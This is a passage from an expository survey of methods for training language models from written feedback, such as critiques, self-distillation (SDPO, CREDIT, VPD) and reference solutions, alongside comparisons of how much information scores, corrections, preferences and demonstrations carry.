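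In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts using only 100 critiques, which they wrote themselves. A model rewrote summaries in response to the critiques, and GPT-3 was trained on chosen rewrites. Judges preferred its summaries to the posters' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the original summaries. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so that gap could be chance, though the model trained on rewrites also won 57% of direct comparisons with the other model. The critiques clearly influenced the rewrites, since 72% of the chosen rewrites dealt with at least one point in the critique, compared with 15% when the model rewrote the summary without seeing it.

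In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), the same group paid annotators to criticise 5,000 summaries, naming the most important fault in each. Collecting the data and running the evaluations cost $40,000. The annotators also wrote summaries, which were much better than the Reddit ones and so set a harder standard. Training on rewrites worked at least as well as training on these human summaries. The best results came from adding a reward model, trained on ordinary preference comparisons, to pick the best of 64 summaries by the trained policy. Judges preferred its picks to the human summaries 50.8% of the time.

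In 2022, the researchers chose among the rewrites by taking the one whose wording was most similar to the critique, but on the larger dataset this was no better than choosing at random. Asking a language model which rewrite followed the critique beat a random choice 56% of the time, and taking the longest rewrite beat a random choice 65% of the time.

### Rewarding the rewrites

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Their first method scores each rewrite and updates the policy by

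A × ∇log π(rewrite | question), where A = reward of the rewrite − mean reward of the first attempts

Subtracting the mean reward of the rewrites, as GRPO would, removes much of the training signal when the critiques are good. If 95% of rewrites are correct, all eight are correct in about two thirds of groups of eight, so every advantage in those groups is zero. Subtracting the mean reward of the first attempts instead gives a correct rewrite a positive advantage, unless the first attempts were all correct too.

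The second method trains the policy to predict the critique of its own response, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. It is less obvious why this should help, since predicting a critique such as "17 × 6 is 102" is not the same as writing a correct solution, but a critique gives the policy something to learn from when every attempt has failed. A policy that solves 3% of problems needs about 30 attempts to get one success, whereas all 30 can have critiques.

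A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, and the policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for first attempts, made without a critique.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Rewarded rewrites | Predicted critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
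| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Stories (score out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles like those in training and modest on mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. Some of the improvement probably comes from the critic, a much larger model whose critiques may supply knowledge that the policy lacks. But the content of the critiques also mattered, since the first method did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

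They also tried giving the policy the critique, letting it answer again and rewarding both answers with GRPO. On most tasks, this barely changed accuracy on first attempts, which was 35.2% on Knights and Knaves. The policy had learned to use critiques, which helps little when it doesn't have one. On one puzzle, however, accuracy on first attempts rose to 95.0%, from 12.5% under ordinary GRPO.

### Rereading the response with the critique in view

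Both of these methods still give every token in a rewrite the same credit. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the critique to divide the credit, and don't need a rewrite. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a question.
2. Each response gets written feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed. If another response in the group was correct, the feedback includes it as a sample solution.
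3. The same model receives a longer prompt, containing the question, the feedback (presented as feedback on an earlier attempt) and an instruction to solve the question correctly.
4. With this prompt in view, the model reads the original response and computes the probability it would now give to each token. It doesn't write anything.
5. The change in a token's log-probability is its advantage, and a policy-gradient update follows.

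This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the policy itself with extra information. If f is the feedback and sₜ is the question plus the tokens so far, the two kinds of advantage are

GRPO: A(aₜ) = reward − mean reward of the group, the same for every t

SDPO: A(aₜ) = log π(aₜ | f, sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)

For the pens problem, the feedback is the earlier critique: "17 × 6 is 102, because 60 + 42 = 102. Your later steps were right for the number you had." The probabilities below are invented, and each number is one token.

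| Text so far | Policy wrote | Probability without critique | Probability with critique | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = | 112 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 | −0.6 |
| 112 − 30 = | 82 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 | −0.6 |
| 82 ÷ 8 = | 10.25 | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 | −0.6 |

Almost all the blame falls on the multiplication. SDPO also computes advantages for tokens that the policy didn't write, in practice the 100 most likely at each position, so the feedback is instructive as well as evaluative. If the critique raises the probability of 102 from 0.60 to 0.98, then 102 gets an advantage of +0.49, although it doesn't appear in this response.

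The result depends on how the model uses the feedback. Suppose the feedback is a correct solution from another attempt, and the model tends to copy it. After "112 − 30 =", the model may now shift probability to 72, lowering the probability of 82 from 0.95 to 0.50. The correct subtraction would then get an advantage of −0.64, which is no better than GRPO.

### Results on programming and science

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. The model reached 42.7% when it was trained to imitate the successful responses it had written with access to the feedback, which is close to the method of Scheurer and colleagues.

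Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that these figures come from the same 131 problems used for training. The evaluation added hidden tests but did not measure whether the policy could solve new problems. SDPO's lead over GRPO varies between laboratories. A later study at Salesforce got 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO on this benchmark.

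Both the information in the feedback and its division among tokens seem to help. When the researchers gave every token in a response the average of that response's SDPO advantages, the policy still beat GRPO, but by less than with a separate advantage for each token. They also varied the feedback. After 60 steps, the policy scored 39.9% with only error messages and test results, 42.6% with only its own successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Adding the written feedback to the successful attempts therefore raised the score by about 6 points.

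SDPO's gains over GRPO grew with model size. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO was only slightly better for the smallest models and much better for the larger ones. It was worse than GRPO on an older 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Mixing the two advantages, with nine tenths of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

SDPO can also run without written feedback, using only the policy's correct attempts. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%, with responses less than a third as long. After five hours of training, however, GRPO was ahead in biology for both models tested (59.9% to 56.8% and 55.8% to 52.8%) and in tool use for one of them (65.0% to 62.1%).

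Written feedback had the clearest advantage over a score on problems the policy could hardly ever solve, because an error message is informative from the first failure. On nine very hard programming problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for keeping feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt. At the start, the model with feedback in its prompt scored zero on most of the hard problems. It could identify some of its mistakes even though it couldn't write a correct program, and that was enough for the policy to improve.

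### Credit that ignores the question

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what SDPO's advantage measures. If the model's probabilities with and without the feedback are consistent with each other, Bayes' rule gives

log π(aₜ | f, sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) = log P(f | sₜ, aₜ) − log P(f | sₜ)

The right-hand side measures how much easier the token makes the feedback to predict. If the feedback is the correct answer, 9, then 112 gets a negative advantage because it makes a 9 less likely. The formula works less well for critiques. A critique of 112 is easier to predict once someone has written 112, so strict Bayesian reasoning would give the mistake a positive advantage. SDPO's prompt avoids this by attributing the critique to an earlier attempt and asking for a correct attempt.

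A token can make the feedback easier to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. On one programming problem, the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues test for this by swapping in an unrelated question while keeping the response and the feedback. If the model still considers a token likely, its credit is at least partly generic. Their repair, CREDIT, changes the advantage to

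A(aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ | f, sₜ′)

where sₜ′ contains the unrelated question and λ is 0.1. A token with a probability of 0.9 under the wrong question gains only 0.01 from the second term, while one with a probability of 0.001 gains 0.69. Specific tokens thus rise relative to stock phrases.

On science questions and tool use, CREDIT raised the average from 66.0% to 67.0% for a Qwen3 model and from 63.8% to 68.2% for an OLMo model. Most of the OLMo gain came from biology and tool use, where SDPO had done poorly. On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT raised the score from 48.1% to 49.8%, with about 1% more training time. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty, which was ±5 to 12 points on each science or tool-use task. Larger values of λ made the results worse.

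A token can also be right without being specific to the question, and vice versa. After "17 × 6 =", a model assigns 102 a high probability whatever the original question was, so CREDIT treats correct arithmetic much like a stock phrase. At λ = 0.1, this would hardly change the −3.00 for writing 112.

### When the model misreads the critique

Self-distillation assumes that the model understands the critique. Suppose a weak model takes "your later steps were right" as praise for the whole response, and its probability of 112 rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The mistake then gets an advantage of +0.41, and training reinforces it. Scheurer and colleagues observed this limit in 2022, when they asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest model did it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%. Much smaller models can use feedback now, but SDPO's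 poor result with the Qwen2.5 model suggests that the limit still exists.

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, train the model to read critiques better. If q is the model with critique c in view, and π is the model without it, a response y has the implied reward

r(y) = β log [ q(y | question, c) / π(y | question) ]

Apart from the constant β, this is the sum of the SDPO advantages over the response. For the faulty answer in the table above, it is −2.96β. A teacher that reads critiques well should give correct responses a higher total than wrong ones, and training can enforce this directly:

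loss = −log σ(r(correct) − δ) − log σ(δ − r(wrong))

where δ is the midpoint between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses. Each response has its own critique, so the loss scores responses separately, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss. The method, variational policy distillation (VPD), alternates between this step and ordinary self-distillation. One network plays both roles, with five updates to the policy for each update to the teacher.

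| Task and model | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 74.3% |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Science, OLMo3-7B | 65.7% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

In the science rows, the feedback was a correct attempt by the same policy. When the model instead wrote critiques of its own failures, VPD did about as well, scoring 72.0% with the smaller Qwen3 model and 78.1% with the larger, and still beat SDPO. During training on code, SDPO's ability to distinguish correct responses from wrong ones declined while VPD's kept improving, which supports the idea that an untrained teacher eventually stops providing a useful training signal.

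Training the teacher makes each run 30% to 55% longer than an SDPO run, and the results depend on how often the teacher is updated. With the smaller Qwen3 model, updating the teacher after every policy update lowered the science average from 74.3% to 70.2%, and updating it after every ten lowered the average to 69.3%, about the same as GRPO's.

VPD also did worse than GRPO in two settings, competition mathematics and training a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. SDPO's accuracy fell to nearly zero with the base model, presumably because the model couldn't use the feedback. VPD delayed the collapse in both settings. Li and colleagues suggest that imprecise guidance on each token restricts the policy's exploration, which hurts performance more in mathematics than in other subjects. Research on teachers that can see the answer offers a more specific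 explanation.

### Teachers that know the answer

In competition mathematics, the feedback is often a worked solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher a reference solution to each problem and found that the policy matched GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens in training. But giving the teacher the solution can discourage the policy from checking its work. Suppose the policy writes 17 × 6 = 102 and continues, "Wait, let me check." The teacher already has the right number, so it gives "Wait" a low probability, and the update makes checking less likely. In use, the policy won't have the solution, and checking would help it catch errors such as 17 × 6 = 112.

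Kim and colleagues measured this loss of hesitation with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 problems that were difficult for it. On its own, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem, including 183 expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" and "maybe". With a full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and nine such expressions. They then trained copies of the model on 800 responses of each kind. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the hesitant responses and to 20.2% after training on the confident ones. Since the answers in both sets were all correct, the harm came from how the responses reached them. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar falls in four models trained on their own reasoning with the uncertainty suppressed, including one from 50% to 30%.

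The problem also appears when the policy writes the responses itself, as in SDPO. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that reason at length, using reference solutions as feedback. All five got worse on three mathematics competitions, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The largest fall was 17% of the model's original accuracy. For that model, they also varied the teacher:

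| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, question only | 39.2% |
| Larger model, question and solution | 35.0% |
| Student's own starting copy, question and solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped until the researchers gave it the solution, which is good evidence that the solution caused the harm rather than distillation. In one response that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution assigned the word "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did, which gave the word an advantage of −12.70.

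Kaur and colleagues don't claim that losing words that express uncertainty causes the fall in accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by training a policy with GRPO, without a teacher, and penalising ten such words. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. The loss of hesitation seems to account for at least part of the fall in accuracy. The rest may come from choices that these words don't mark.

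Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's strong results on programming and chemistry to the limited variety of the problems. The chemistry questions are of only six main types, and the programming problems were the same in training and evaluation. In their own experiments with up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly got high scores on the training problems while its responses became shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO, and on unseen competition problems it stayed below the original model even after training on about 14,000. A confident style works for problems that the policy has effectively practised, but unfamiliar ones need more checking. The length limit also matters, since the policies trained by Kaur and colleagues did as well as the originals or better when responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, but fell behind when the limit was 32,000 or more.

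Giving the teacher a reference solution also doesn't reliably make it a better guide after a mistake. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared the continuations that a model preferred with and without the reference solution, at about 150 points in failed attempts where a verified error had occurred. The smallest model's choices led to a correct answer 63.1% of the time with the solution and 57.4% without it. The solution made no clear difference for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

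The simplest repair is to give the teacher less information. Kaur and colleagues found that giving it only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution, though it also brought smaller gains on short responses. Kim and colleagues reduced the damage by removing the long reasoning from the solution and keeping only the final write-up, but the policy still performed worse than the original model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, also attributes the damage to the kind of information, not to self-distillation itself. If so, a critique that identifies one mistake should be safer than a full solution, since it leaves most of the work to the policy. The company Cursor trains its programming agent Composer 2.5 in roughly this way, adding a short hint to the teacher's prompt. But none of these mathematics experiments compared critiques with solutions,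 so it remains a guess that critiques are safer.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher should change during training. Kim and colleagues got better results by keeping it fixed, because a teacher that updates along with the policy becomes more confident as the policy does, and then trains the policy to be more confident still. On LiveCodeBench, Hübotter and colleagues found that slowly changing teachers gave slightly better results (49.3% and 50.6%) than a fixed one (48.8%). A teacher that changed as fast as the policy gave only 36.1%, and training eventually broke down.

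Another repair leaves the solution in the teacher's prompt but changes the teacher's hidden states. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, noticed that trained policies sometimes justified a step by citing a reference solution that wasn't in their prompt. They identified two directions in the model's hidden states, one associated with citing the reference and the other with reconsidering a step. When computing the teacher's probabilities, they pushed its hidden states away from the first direction and towards the second. They then trained the policy on these probabilities without adjusting its own hidden states. The policy was more accurate on competition mathematics than one trained by plain self-distillation, and it reconsidered its steps and cited missing references about as often as the original model.

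## How much each kind of feedback recovers

Ye and Benton compared methods by the performance gap that each recovered, but that figure depends on the task, the policy and the training algorithm. Four more general measures for comparing a score with a correction or a demonstration are the information each carries, the number of attempts each saves the learner, the reward functions each rules out, and the behavior of policies trained on each. These measures often rank the kinds of feedback differently.

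### Bits per label

Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. A pass-or-fail label carries the most information when the learner can't predict it. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the label carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 when p is 0.5. If only 1% of attempts succeed, a success is worth 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail and each failure is worth only 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08.

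Giving the learner the right answer provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability the policy had assigned to it. The worse the policy, the more information the right answer provides and the less a score provides.

| Policy's success rate | Bits in a pass-or-fail label | Bits in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

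A preference also carries at most one bit. If a reward model already gives the chosen response an 88% chance of being preferred, the label carries about half a bit on average. A rating on an eight-point scale like Anthropic's could carry up to three bits, but only up to one if all that is kept is which response was better. Marking the first wrong step of the pens answer has four possible outcomes (one of three steps, or no error), so it carries at most two bits.

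How much a label helps depends on what information the learner already has. If the policy fails only at the multiplication, a learner with that information could locate the error from the score alone, and the cross would add nothing. GRPO lacks that information, so it spreads the penalty over every token.

### Bits per response

Scores look much less informative when measured per token of the response. Toby Ord makes this calculation in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, a language model can predict most of that information from the preceding text, so each token of ordinary text gives it about 3 bits. At that rate, a demonstration of 10,000 tokens would carry 30,000 bits, whereas a score for a response of that length carries at most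 one bit. Agents that write a million tokens per task get less than a millionth of a bit per token.

John Schulman makes a similar argument in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The information in a training example grows with the number of tokens in supervised learning but stays roughly constant in policy-gradient training, because everything the policy learns about a response comes through its advantage, a single number.

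The company tested a consequence of this using LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. If scores carry little information, a very small add-on should be able to store it. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses to each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits at one bit per response. The smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with about 3 million parameters, matched the results of training the whole model. In supervised learning, small add-ons did worse than training the whole model on larger datasets.

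The result is consistent with Schulman's argument, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed. A useful change in behaviour might need few parameters for some other reason. All the reinforcement learning experiments rewarded correct final answers, so they don't show whether marks or critiques would need a larger add-on.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works much better than you would expect from these figures. In Song and colleagues' experiments, for example, GRPO used only scores and made a policy several times more accurate on logic puzzles.

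This is partly because the bits in a score are all about success, while some of those in a demonstration are not. The pens demonstration, for example, includes the choice to write that 12 boxes "remain", when "are left" would have done just as well. A policy that imitates the demonstration learns this wording along with the method, though the wording doesn't help it get the right answer. Ord makes the same point about text from the internet, much of which has little value for any particular task.

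How much feedback a policy needs also depends on what it can already do. If a trained language model already uses eight methods on some type of problem and only one works, three bits are enough to identify it. Learning a language from scores alone would take vastly more. Developers often train a policy on examples before reinforcement learning because scores carry almost no information until the policy sometimes succeeds.

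Policies often learn less from imitating their own successful responses than from a policy gradient. Although imitation gives every token a target, the policy wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the response succeeded. Imitation also discards the failed responses.

Ord also warns that these figures are upper limits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few. He guesses that the shortage of information will limit how broadly a model improves more than how good it gets at the tasks it trains on. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

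### Attempts needed to find the answer

The number of bits does not directly measure how long a learner needs to find a good response. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simple model of a reasoning problem. The solution has L steps, and each step has S options, only one of which is right. The learner submits a complete solution, gets feedback and tries again.

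A problem with four steps and ten options at each step has 10,000 possible solutions. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is right, the learner has to try them one at a time. If the feedback shows where the first error is, the learner can try options for the first step until the error moves to a later step, then keep that option and work on the next step. If the feedback also corrects the first error, the learner gets the right option for that step immediately. A full solution gives the right options for all four steps.

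| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | S = 10, L = 4 | Most attempts needed | Bits from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | S^L | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0015 |
| Place of the first error | S × L | 40 | 37 | 0.52 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 4 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Full solution | constant | constant | 2 | 13.3 |

The formulas in the second column come from Xu and colleagues. The last two columns come from counting cases in this example, assuming every solution is equally likely at the start. The number of attempts includes the successful one.

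Here, measuring information in bits and counting attempts lead to the same conclusion, provided we compare average information rather than the maximum. The place of the first error has five possible values, so it can carry at most 2.3 bits, not much more than the score's maximum of 1 bit. But nearly every score is a 0 that the learner could have predicted, so on average the place of the error carries about 350 times as much information.

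Language models do better than chance at each step, which makes a score more useful than the table suggests. Suppose a policy gets each step right 70% of the time. On a four-step problem, it needs about 4.2 attempts on average to succeed with scores alone. If the feedback locates the first error and the policy rewrites the solution from that point, it needs about 2.7. On a 40-step problem, it needs about 1.6 million attempts with scores alone and about 18 when the feedback locates the first error. Locating the error therefore helps far more on long problems. This may partly explain why step labels made little difference on school mathematics but a clear difference on competition problems.

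### What the search measure assumes

Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension as the length of the longest series of attempts in which, before each one, at least two explanations of the task fit all the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for that attempt. The dimension is therefore small when each piece of feedback rules out many explanations.

To use it, they assume that the learner's candidate explanations include the true one, and that the learner can work out what reward each explanation implies for any response and check whether an explanation fits a piece of feedback. The feedback may be noisy, as long as no false explanation fits it better on average than the true one. A model that misreads critiques violates the checking assumption, and a teacher who consistently marks the wrong step violates the noise assumption.

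Under these assumptions, they prove that richer feedback is never harder to learn from than rewards by this measure, as long as it reflects every difference in reward. They also give an algorithm, HELiX, whose total shortfall over T attempts grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension. Because of the square root, the guarantee improves less than the dimension in the table does. Going from a score to the location of the first error divides the dimension by 250 but the bound by only about 16, if nothing else changes.

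The dimension is not a lower bound on difficulty, so a large value doesn't prove that a task is hard. If the feedback gives the best response but no information about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one attempt. In the four-step puzzle, however, learning from scores is slow, because any method needs at least about 5,000 attempts on average to find the solution.

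The puzzle also involves only one problem. A full solution ends the search immediately, but it may teach the learner little about the next problem. In the paper's experiments, a language model earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper when it used HELiX than when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This supports the algorithm, but the experiments compared ways of using feedback, not kinds of feedback.

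### Feedback as a choice

To do well on new problems, a learner needs some idea of what the teacher values. This suggests measuring how much a learner can infer from feedback by counting the possible rewards still consistent with it. Doing this for preferences, corrections and demonstrations requires a common way to interpret them.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating each piece of feedback as a choice. The person has a set of options, each corresponding to some behaviour, and chooses among them with Boltzmann rationality, as in inverse reinforcement learning, so that better options are likelier:

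P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the chosen option, ψ(c) is the behaviour it corresponds to, r is the reward, and the sum covers every option c′. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the best option.

If the person is perfectly reliable, each choice implies that the chosen behaviour has at least as much reward as every alternative, which gives one inequality per alternative. The kinds of feedback differ in which alternatives the person chooses from.

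| Feedback | What the person chooses from |
|---|---|
| Preference | The two responses shown |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made |
| Demonstration | Every response the person could have produced |
| Switching a robot off | Stopping the robot, or letting it continue |
| Marking the best passage | Every passage of the same length |

Jeon and colleagues suggest the last kind as a hypothetical example and call it "credit assignment" feedback.

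A preference gives the learner one inequality, while a demonstration gives one for every alternative. But nobody sees those alternatives, so the learner has to assume what they were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward. In the pens demonstration, the teacher counts whole boxes. If the learner assumes that the teacher also considered multiplying 17 by 6 and rejected it, it will conclude that counting boxes is the better method, when the teacher may not have thought of multiplying.

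The kind of feedback a person chooses to give can also be informative. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, that suggests stopping was more appropriate.

### Which rewards remain possible

Whether preferences or demonstrations recover more about the reward can depend on the amount of feedback, as a small example shows. Suppose the reward is c × correct + p × polite, as in the earlier example but without length. The four possible answers are each correct or wrong, and polite or blunt. The teacher values both qualities, but correctness more. Only the ratio and signs of c and p affect how the answers rank, so each possible reward can be represented as a direction on a circle.

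| Feedback | What it implies | Share of the circle left |
|---|---|---|
| One preference, for a blunt correct answer over a blunt wrong one | c ≥ 0 | 1/2 |
| One demonstration, which is correct and polite | c ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0 | 1/4 |
| Every possible preference | c ≥ p ≥ 0 | 1/8 |

One demonstration rules out more possible reward functions than one preference comparison does. But a good teacher's demonstrations are all both correct and polite, so further ones add nothing. To learn that correctness matters more than politeness, the learner needs a comparison between a blunt correct answer and a polite wrong one.

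In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ranked four kinds of feedback in a simulated grid with two features, and found that the ranking changed with the amount given. They measured the area of the set of rewards consistent with perfect feedback. With five pieces of a single kind of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

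A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, but it doesn't rank the other routes. Comparisons can rank any two routes, including two bad ones or two with different starting points. Corrections can also rank two bad routes, but only if both start from the same point. An emergency stop compares continuing along a route with stopping there, so it gives information only about the features on that route.

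The proof that comparisons eventually recover the most holds almost by definition, because a teacher with unlimited comparisons can state every inequality that the other kinds of feedback imply, plus others that they don't. It is harder to know when comparisons would overtake demonstrations in practice. When the researchers varied the amount of feedback from 1 to 20 randomly chosen pieces, demonstrations left the smallest set throughout, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces.

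The reversal came sooner in an experiment by Jeon and colleagues, whose algorithm chose the most informative question each time. Over ten questions, demonstrations narrowed the set quickly before their effect levelled off, while comparisons narrowed it more slowly but further. When both were available, starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons usually worked best.

### Choosing the question and the setting

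The choice of question can matter more than the kind of feedback. In one of Larian and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, which was by far the most important thing to avoid. When questions were chosen at random, emergency stops taught the reward better than comparisons, although stops came last in the two-feature grid. The teacher tended to stop the agent just before it entered the lava. Two randomly chosen routes seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons revealed little about it.

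As with demonstrations alone, no amount of feedback in one setting is guaranteed to identify the reward. If every route in a grid crosses the same number of grey squares, no feedback from that grid can show how much the teacher dislikes grey. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose choosing a few settings that reveal different things, then choosing the feedback within them. They tested this method on two families of 50 grids, holding out 10 in each. With comparisons chosen this way, the agent behaved perfectly or almost perfectly on the held-out grids, but it made clear mistakes with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback.

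However, the method requires a teacher who already knows the exact reward and how every training grid works. If developers could write the reward down, they wouldn't need to learn it from feedback. The result is better read as showing how much feedback could achieve with ideal questions.

### How policies behave after training

A smaller set of possible rewards is useful only if it leads to better behaviour. Metz and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, training reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback across ten tasks, including simulated robots that run or swim, a robot arm and motorway driving.

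| Feedback | What the simulated teacher supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A number from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | A stretch by an expert policy |
| Correction | An expert's stretch from the same starting point as the learner's, if it was better |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
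| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups |

For each task, they generated 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups, and trained a policy on each resulting reward model. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons on several tasks. On three tasks, some policies did as well as the experts. For the swimming robot and a four-legged one, policies trained with any kind of feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

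Descriptions probably succeeded in large part because of how the researchers defined them. Each simulated description gave the reward for a single kind of step, so much of the credit assignment was already done. A rating covered up to 50 steps, and the reward model had to divide the credit among them. A person providing descriptions would have to judge the average value of thousands of kinds of situation, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions would be difficult.

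The study also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward hardly predicted how well the trained policy did. Reward models for the four-legged robot agreed closely with the true reward, but the policies were poor. For a simulated humanoid, policies came close to expert level with reward models that agreed much less, especially the one trained on demonstrations. This is a serious problem for any measure based on how closely the learner has identified the reward. The reward model has to be right about the behaviour the policy tries during training, and average agreement over recorded behaviour doesn't measure that. Tien and colleagues' robots failed for a related reason, despite reward models with over 90% accuracy.

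### Noisy and combined feedback

People make mistakes, so Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the feedback. Ratings and comparisons lost much of their agreement with the true reward as the errors increased. Descriptions held up better, both in agreement and in the policies they produced. Demonstrations were also less affected, though their agreement was low to begin with. Moderate noise sometimes improved policies trained on corrections. The researchers suspect the noise stopped the reward model from relying too much on small differences between similar stretches of behavior.

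These comparisons are rough because the errors took different forms. The researchers changed the number in a rating, but altered the recorded situations and actions in a demonstration, and it isn't obvious when two such errors are equally large. Real mistakes are also often systematic, like a preference for long answers, which random noise doesn't simulate.

Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of the six reward models, both equally and with more weight on the confident ones. For one running robot, the combination did as well as the best single kind. For a walking robot, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse. Early tests suggested that a well-chosen subset would do better than all six. Adding another kind of feedback can therefore worsen the results if its reward model is poor, even though the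 feedback adds information.

### Instructions and descriptions

In *How to Talk so AI Will Learn*, Sumers et al. (2022) compare two kinds of language feedback. Instructions tell the learner which action to take, and descriptions give it information about the reward. They find that instructions are better when the learner receives frequent guidance, and descriptions are better when it has to act for longer without help.

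In an invented example, a learner picks one of three fruits on each visit to a market. A red fruit is worth 2, a green one 0 and a brown one −2. Firm fruit is worth 1 more and soft fruit 1 less. Colours and textures are equally common, and the learner knows none of this at first. Today the learner chooses between a firm red fruit, a soft red one and a firm green one.

With the instruction "take the firm red one", the learner earns 3 today. If it takes the instruction literally, it learns nothing about other choices and will earn an average of 0 on later visits. With the description "red fruit is worth 2", the learner chooses at random between the two red fruits and earns an average of 2 today. On later visits, it will choose a red fruit whenever there is one and earn an average of 1.11 per visit.

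| Number of visits | Total after the instruction | Total after the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
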